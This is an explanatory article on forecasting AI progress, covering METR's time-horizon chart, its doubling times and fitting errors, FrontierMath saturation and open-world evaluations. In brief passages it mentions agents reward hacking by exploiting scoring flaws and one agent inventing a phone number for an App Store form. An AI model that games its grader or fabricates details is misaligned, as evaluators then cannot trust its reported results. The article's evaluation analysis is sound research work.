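# Forecasting AI progress from benchmark trends and real-world task evidence

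## Benchmark trends, case evidence and claims about the pace of progress

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how capable AI models are now, how fast they are improving, and when they will be able to do a particular task. Forecasters rely mostly on two kinds of evidence. The first is scores on standard tests, which they plot against the models' release dates and extrapolate. The second is observations of AI models doing real work, or something close to it, such as building and shipping software or running a small shop. The test scores get far more attention. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that a single chart from METR, a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley that tests AI models, had become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. Much of the disagreement about the pace of progress comes from people using one kind of evidence to support a claim that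 only another kind could support.

### Benchmarks, agents and open-ended tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI models. A task can be as small as picking the shell script from four file names, one of which ends in ".sh". Models were given this task in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and it takes a person about three seconds.

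A model can answer a short question in one go, but evaluators give longer jobs to agents, which are AI models that act in many steps using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. Kwa and colleagues at METR asked agents to infer conversion rules from examples and write a script that converts data files from one format to another. Skilled people needed 56 minutes for this task. They need about eight hours for a harder one, which is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

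Kwa and colleagues scored all of these automatically, using a program instead of human judges. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an example of automatic scoring. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, regardless of the reasoning. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run hundreds of tasks on every new model, but it also limits which tasks can be included, because the test's designers must define success in advance precisely enough for a program to check it.

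In an open-ended task, the goal, method and standard of success are not fully specified in advance. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app, wrote and hosted a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and waited ten days for reviewers to approve the app. Approval doesn't establish the app's quality, and its sound switch does nothing. Kapoor and colleagues call such tests open-world evaluations. These use a few long, messy tasks in real settings, and people judge them by closely reading what the agent did.

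### Level, rate, acceleration and date

"AI is advancing fast" can mean several things, and they need different data.

A claim about AI progress may concern the current level of capability. METR expresses this level as a time horizon, which is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Evaluators can measure the level with only one model, but they need a broad sample of tasks, human times for those tasks, and adequate elicitation (the prompting, tools, budget and help that bring out a model's best performance). Even then, the estimate is imprecise. METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

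A claim about the rate of growth requires applying the same measure to a series of models with known release dates. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this rate more than any single model's horizon because it is less affected by errors that all the models share. If the sample of tasks happens to be easy for AI models, for example, every model's horizon comes out too long, but most of that error cancels out when the rate is calculated.

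Acceleration is a change in that rate, and it is much harder to establish. It requires many dated points before and after the supposed break, and a measure that behaves the same way throughout. Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one statistically estimated score for each of more than a hundred models. The best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Epoch AI also finds a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons from October 2024. METR's own fits also point to acceleration, with a doubling time of 196 days over the full series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

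There is decent evidence that something sped up in 2024, but it is less clear by how much. A 40% speedup would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, while 89 days is about three months. METR published an interval for the 131-day estimate (107 to 161 days) but not for the 89-day one. The estimates also depend on the tasks used. On METR's previous task suite, the same two periods gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old GPT-4 models and raised those for recent models, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same.

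The most recent estimates are the least certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, above METR's earlier trend line, but that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration in those months could be a statistical artefact.

Finally, forecasting the date of a future milestone requires a level, a rate, some reason to think the rate will hold, and an argument that crossing a given line on the chart amounts to reaching the milestone. People tend to skip that last argument. In what they called a naive extrapolation, Kwa and colleagues projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Many readers took this as a forecast that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's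 Misreading It* disputes that reading because the tasks behind the chart are tidy, isolated technical projects. Kwa and colleagues had themselves scored their longer tasks for "messiness" out of 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas they would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15, a difference that adding more points to the same chart would not remove.

### The arithmetic of doubling times

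If a quantity doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Over a year that gives

growth per year = 2^(365/*d*)

A doubling time of 207 days means 365/207 = 1.76 doublings a year, or growth of about 3.4 times a year (2^1.76). At 131 days there are 2.79 doublings and growth of about 7 times a year, and at 89 days there are 4.1 doublings and growth of about 17 times. Because the doubling time is in the exponent, halving it squares the yearly growth factor. The uncertainty interval of 166 to 240 days around the 207-day estimate corresponds to growth of 4.6 down to 2.9 times a year.

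The formula can be rearranged to project dates. Growing from a horizon *H*₀ to a horizon *H*₁ takes *d* × log₂(*H*₁/*H*₀) days. METR estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. A horizon of 167 hours is about 31 times as long, or just under five doublings.

| Doubling time | Models in the fit | Growth per year | 167-hour horizon, starting from Claude Opus 4.5 |
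|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | about 3.4 times | September 2028 |
| 131 days | since 2023 (METR) | about 7 times | September 2027 |
| 89 days | since 2024 (METR) | about 17 times | February 2027 |

These dates show how much a projection depends on which years are fitted, but they are not forecasts. They also show why an error in the level matters less than an error in the rate. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were half of METR's estimate, each date would be later by one doubling time, which is three months in the bottom row and seven in the top one. An error in the rate would change the time needed for every doubling. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, accordingly advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it.

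### Saturation: the case of FrontierMath

All of this assumes a measure that keeps rising as models improve, but most benchmarks stop rising within a few years. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Lee describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Since 2024, all the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, which leaves little room for legitimate improvement because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

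Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's benchmark, rose the same way but much faster. Professional mathematicians wrote its original 50 problems, which can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI made two public and tested models on the other 48. In July 2025 the best model solved three of the 48 (6.3%), according to Wolf (2025) in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, and most of the other leading models solved none. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced 97.6% for the model of that name, on a corrected set of problems.

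The test changed during the fourteen months in which scores rose from 6% to 98%, so the rise is not a reliable measure of the rate of progress. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI raised the models' token budget (roughly, how much text they may read and write per problem) tenfold in November 2025, and repaired a faulty grader and a faulty problem in January 2026. Epoch AI made a bigger revision in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, which left 43, two of them public.

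Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the same model, GPT-5.5, scored about 35% on the old problem set and 72.5% on the new one. This is a consultancy's blog post, so it is tentative evidence, but if the figures are roughly right, about 37 points of the apparent 91-point gain came from switching problem sets.

Tier 4 also has almost no room left to show improvement. A score of 97.6% means 40 of the 41 private problems, so a successor to GPT-6 Astra could gain at most one problem, worth 2.4 points, whether it was slightly or vastly better. The scale had the same defect at the bottom in July 2025, when models of quite different ability all scored zero. A test like this can measure progress only while scores are in the middle of the range, and Tier 4 scores were there for about a year.

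Scores from a harder test cannot extend the trend line either. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 unsolved problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős and requires a proof or disproof that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it and 98% on the easier test, so joining the two tests into one line would falsely show a drop in the model's mathematical ability.

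Long trends therefore need a common scale that spans many tests. METR uses human working time, and Epoch AI uses its statistical index. These scales also saturate, though less visibly. METR's scale has no maximum score, but once a model solves most of the longest tasks, they can no longer set an upper bound on its time horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) was describing METR's measure as saturated.

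### Many tidy points or a few detailed cases

Benchmarks are attractive because they provide many comparable data points. Kwa and colleagues tested twelve frontier models, running each agent about eight times on each of 170 tasks, or well over a thousand runs per model. The App Store test was one run of one agent and cost about $1,000.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. They overstate it because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, and because test questions leak into training data. They understate it when an agent that could do the work is stopped by a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, or runs out of a small budget. In a single closely watched run, people can clear such obstacles and see what happens next. Kapoor and colleagues intervened five times, only once because of a failing of the agent, which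 had lost track of login details it already had. The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, in a run that a pass/fail score would have recorded as a pass.

However, one success is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds in one of twenty attempts on average still has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, since chance variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents. Repeating the test a year later does not give a straightforward comparison either, because the internet the agent uses will have changed. A case can therefore support one kind of level claim, that an agent can do the task at least once under good conditions. Estimating a success rate would require a series of cases under matching conditions, which real settings lack.

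Much of the evidence falls between ordinary benchmarks and open-world evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues arrange evaluations in five steps: single questions, open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that record only outcomes, agent benchmarks whose logs people also study, and open-world evaluations. The boundaries between these steps are not sharp. For example, GDPval, a set of long professional tasks from OpenAI, is close to an open-world evaluation when experts grade the results by hand, but much closer to an ordinary benchmark when a language model grades them.

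Epoch AI describes several tests that aim to be realistic while still allowing comparison. In MirrorCode, agents rebuild large software packages from scratch, though in a highly structured setting. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from freelancing platforms, and people grade the agent's work against a human's. Andon Café, the most realistic of the three, is a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Epoch AI expects more such tests, perhaps as case studies that evaluators repeat with each new generation of models, which would begin to supply the missing series of results over time.

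Uplift studies measure how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. In a randomised trial by METR, software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. The Indian Express reported that in a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that AI tools were by then probably making developers about 20% faster. AI companies also keep records of the tasks that agents complete in the companies' own work. These records cover many real tasks, but the company that sells the model chooses the measure and decides what to publish.

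## How a time-horizon chart is built and what it shows

A time-horizon chart plots each AI model's time horizon against the date its developer announced it. METR maintains the best-known one, using the method that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025. They collected tasks, timed skilled people doing them and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures to estimate its horizon, and fitted a line through the horizons of successive models to estimate the trend.

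### Choosing tasks and timing people

Kwa and colleagues took their 170 tasks from three sets. Ninety-seven are software tasks from HCAST that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are research-engineering tasks in machine learning from RE-Bench, each eight hours long. The other 66 are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps in a developer's work that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of file names. Kwa and colleagues needed these short tasks to measure models from before 2023. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of two seconds, so it would fail nearly everything in the other two sets.

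Between the extremes, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Kwa and colleagues judge that the shortest tasks with economic value on their own take about an hour, and that eight-hour tasks are valuable software projects.

To measure how long the tasks take, the researchers hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of experience. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

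People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, compared with 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks. Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. Kwa and colleagues had no usable human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated the lengths themselves.

### Running the agents

METR now runs each agent six times per task, compared with about eight in the original study, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page with the current chart. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps), and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability.

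After the main runs, evaluators check whether the agent had a large enough token budget and look for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review each one and decide whether to change its score. Each point on the chart therefore reflects a fair amount of human judgement, even though a program does the initial scoring. All of this takes at least one to two weeks per model.

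The next step requires a pass or fail for every run. Some tasks give a graded score instead, so Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark for these based on human performance. The mark is the target that the human professionals also had to reach for HCAST tasks, and the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours for RE-Bench tasks.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

Longer tasks are harder for agents, and Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near 100% to near 0%:

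P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes skilled people, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the predicted chance of success is one half. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *h* and *b* that best match the agent's record of passes and failures.

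Some tasks come in families of near-variants, and a large family could dominate the fit. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts three times as much as a task with no variants, instead of nine.

The formula is close to one from item response theory, which statisticians use to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of an exam question. They normally estimate difficulty from who gets the question right. Kwa and colleagues instead use the time humans take to complete a task, so the horizon is in minutes or hours rather than abstract points.

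This substitution assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

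### The slope, worked out for Claude Opus 4.5

METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the original 170 tasks. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the slope.

At the 80% horizon, the formula has to equal 0.8. This happens when the exponential term is 0.25, so that

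*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) = ln 4 = 1.386

The expression in brackets is the number of doublings between the two horizons. Since 289 minutes is 10.7 times 27 minutes, there are 3.42 doublings, and *b* is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.4 per doubling of task length. The same curve then gives a prediction for a task of any other length:

| Task length in skilled human time | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
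|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

Near the middle of this curve, doubling the length of a task lowers the predicted success rate by only ten percentage points. Raising the rate from 50% to 80% requires a task almost eleven times shorter. If *b* were 1, success would fall faster as tasks got longer, and an agent with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 1 hour 51 minutes. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies slopes of about 0.5 to 0.7, so the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 was shallower than theirs. The Decoder noted that the model's 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models, so its advantage was mainly on longer tasks.

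A shallow slope means that human time only roughly indicates how hard a task is for an AI model. METR illustrates this with GPT-5, whose horizon on the original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If tasks of equal length were about equally hard for it, its success rate would drop much more sharply around the horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a particular two-hour job, because it may be able to do that job every time or never.

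The shallow slope also makes the horizon imprecise. If doubling the task length lowers the success rate by ten points, then a ten-point error in the success rate on tasks near the horizon changes the estimate by a factor of about two. On the original tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 21 hours. METR attributed the upper end to noise from having too few long tasks.

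Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, criticizes the low bar of 50%, objecting that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. His case against the 50% level is strong. If the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 held up to 99% success, the model's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

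The objection applies less to the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207, a difference within the margin of error. If the slope of the success curve stays fixed, the 80% horizon follows the same trend with a delay. With a slope of 0.4, the 50% horizon has to double 3.4 times before an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks where it now succeeds half the time. That takes about 15 months at a doubling time of 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023.

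### From horizons to a trend

To estimate the trend, Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date. The doubling time in days is 1 divided by the line's slope in doublings per day, so their doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a slope of 0.0048.

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by simulating how the results would vary with a different sample of tasks. A program draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and recalculates all the results from that sample. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times gives the interval of 166 to 240 days.

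This procedure treats the human times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons were less robust.

Drawing a straight line on a logarithmic scale also assumes exponential growth. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential curve fitted much better. METR also considered a curve that levels off, but found no sign of slowing in the data. Without a slowdown to fit, small differences in the early points produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The chart therefore can't reliably show where growth might level off, though it may still do so.

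Results for the last models in the original study already suggested faster growth. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006). To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from late 2023 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. The GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16, twice as many as the GPT-4 model. The two sets of failures aren't fully comparable, because o1 solved more of the tasks and so its failures came from harder ones.

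### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon are the time a task takes a human, used as a measure of the task's difficulty. The most common misreading is that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can work for 16 hours on its own. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* makes this misreading easy when it introduces METR as a group that tests how long AI systems can autonomously handle difficult tasks. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have to look up less.

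METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or agents could split the work. A long task in METR's sense is one like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to them and know no more about the project than a new hire or a freelancer would. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any office, nor does a horizon measure the share of a job that an agent can do. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity with the project matters on a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the issues than the code's maintainers did. The agents performed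 about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If those ratios are typical, a two-hour horizon corresponds to work that an experienced insider finishes in 7 to 24 minutes.

The tasks also cover a narrow range of subjects, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A 16-hour horizon on software tasks doesn't show, to use Marcus's example, that a model can watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss its plot sensibly. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

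### Time Horizon 1.1

As models improved, the original suite had too few tasks left that they could not do. Most of the tasks used to calculate the horizon took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026 METR released a new version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST that had passed its quality checks since the first study, removed 15, and revised the description, the human time or both for another 53. The removed or revised tasks generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or opportunities for reward hacking.

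The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the rest are estimates, so the range of task lengths that matters most for new models has the fewest human measurements.

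METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether this affected the results, it ran five models through both systems on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes on Vivaria and 270 on Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them. These differences are small compared with the intervals, and METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

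METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models with estimates on the original suite. It left out some because their developers had withdrawn them, some because they would have needed a different scaffold, and others because they were well behind the frontier when they came out. It did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the full series combines their old horizons with new ones for later models.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks (interval) | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 (interval) |
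|---|---|---|
| Full series from 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, with old values for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new 131-day figure is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only weak evidence that the two estimates agree, because the interval accounts for drawing a completely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. In the revision, the horizons of two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%.

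### The models on the chart

The table below lists horizons for leading models since 2019. The values with intervals in minutes come from Time Horizon 1.1 as METR released it in January 2026. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | Kwa and colleagues |
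| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | | Lee |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | METR |
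| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | on the chart since May 2026 | at least 16 hours | | METR |

The horizon grew nearly ten-thousandfold from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, or about 13 doublings in just under seven years. No plausible error in a single horizon could explain that much growth. Comparisons between neighbouring models are much weaker; for example, the intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap over most of their length. Lee reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and that METR's David Rein responded to the excitement by insisting that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

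When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's entry is therefore a lower bound. The data can't distinguish a true horizon of 20 hours from one of 60, so any growth rate that treats the entry as exact is unsound.

Marcus calls the worry that this model had "broken" the graph a red herring, because models still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if one demands 80% or 95% success. His argument is reasonable for 80%, since that horizon falls among shorter tasks, which the suite has more of. The series can therefore continue for a while with 80% horizons after 50% horizons have become too long for the suite to measure. Kwa and colleagues had already found that the suite is too small to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

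The chart also omits some of the best models, because METR has limited staff and sometimes skips a release. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models that still had no horizon after the May update, so a flat stretch at the end of the chart could just mean that METR had not tested the newest models.

### The update of November 2026

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research and development. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review.

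The difficulty of a task still depends on how long it takes people, but Newsroom America describes the times for the added long tasks as estimates. A horizon of a week therefore probably depends more on researchers' estimates, and less on observed human work, than a horizon of an hour does. Estimates are practical because timing several specialists on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive, and some of them will fail.

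The exponential trend continued with the new tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or grows about tenfold a year. Both figures are second-hand, and the intervals for earlier models were wide, so "about a week" is best read as a rough estimate.

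The original chart showed a doubling time of about seven months for models from 2019 to early 2025, but both press accounts say it showed four months and compare the new result with that figure. Four months is close to METR's January estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. The new estimate of 110 days is between the 131 days and the 89 days for models since 2024, so the update supports the faster growth of recent years but gives no sign of further acceleration in 2026.

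The reported horizons roughly agree with this rate. They rose from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is just under three doublings in a little over nine months, or one every 3.2 months. This estimate compares only two models, measured on different sets of tasks, so it is too rough to distinguish 3.2 months from 3.6. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months after September 2026, they would reach 167 hours, one working month, around April 2027.

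The trend still mainly describes tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for each success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can verify the answers. The method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a new research direction. METR's update also included tasks that require such judgement, and the models did markedly worse on them.

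## Errors in benchmark trend lines and checks against other benchmarks

Errors that affect all models equally mostly cancel out of METR's doubling time. An error that grows with task length or model strength changes the slope of the trend line, which makes the doubling time wrong too. Forecasts depend more on the slope than on the level of the line, but much of the criticism of METR's chart is about the level.

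### Too few long tasks

In early 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks, ranging from one-second actions to 30-hour projects. With so few tasks over such a wide range, a model's horizon depends heavily on which kinds of task are common at each length. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calls this the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The uncertainty is larger for the newest models, and the first interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

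In a list of the method's limitations that METR (2026) published in January, Thomas Kwa, lead author of the original study, writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025, so a few tasks could decide which model ranked highest.

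One of the study's authors told a critic in the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. That was sensible when the best model's time horizon was about an hour, but adding long tasks now is expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's lowest rate of pay, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it.

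This is mostly an error in the level of the trend line, but it also makes the last points the least certain, and those points strongly affect the slope.

### The choice of start date

METR's doubling time is 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Progress may really have sped up, but a shorter window also gives more weight to each error. The table below gives a rough calculation of this effect, using two models at a time. Each row compares an older model with Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR put at 320 minutes. The last two columns halve and double that horizon, which roughly covers METR's interval.

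| First model | Doubling time at 320 minutes | At 160 minutes | At 640 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019, 2 seconds) | 187 days | 202 days | 174 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023, 3.5 minutes) | 151 days | 179 days | 131 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, 60 minutes) | 113 days | 193 days | 80 days |

A factor-of-two error in one model's time horizon changes the doubling time estimated over seven years by about two weeks. Over nine months, the same error can shift the estimate between 80 and 193 days. METR's own fits are less sensitive to such errors because they use all the models in between, but the 89-day figure still comes from less than two years of data.

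The choice of 2024 is also suspect because people started the line there after seeing that later models were above the old trend. A break chosen this way tends to look sharper than it is. The case for faster growth since 2023 is stronger, because METR's interval for the doubling time in that period (107 to 161 days) excludes 196 days.

### Fitting choices

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalized steep slopes, which slightly flattened every model's success curve. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, which made the trend slightly too steep. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

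Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's March note, later tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data. He found that a strong model's horizon can get longer when the model fails very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a one-minute task, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

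The table shows how some of his alternatives change the estimate for that model. The shared-slope figure was calculated backward from his published noise-adjusted figure.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
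| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All the alternatives are below METR's figure but within its interval. The shared slope deserves the most attention because, of Barry's versions, it best predicted results on task families it had not been fitted to. The noise adjustment is much less reliable. It adds noise to the data, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. Barry could not rule out a correction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

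These changes mostly affect older models less, so they tilt the trend line slightly. The increase from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 works out to one doubling every 138 days. The doubling time is 151 days if the end point is 7 hours 38 minutes, and 163 days if it is 5 hours 20 minutes. All three are shorter than the doubling time of about seven months that the original study found.

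### Cheating

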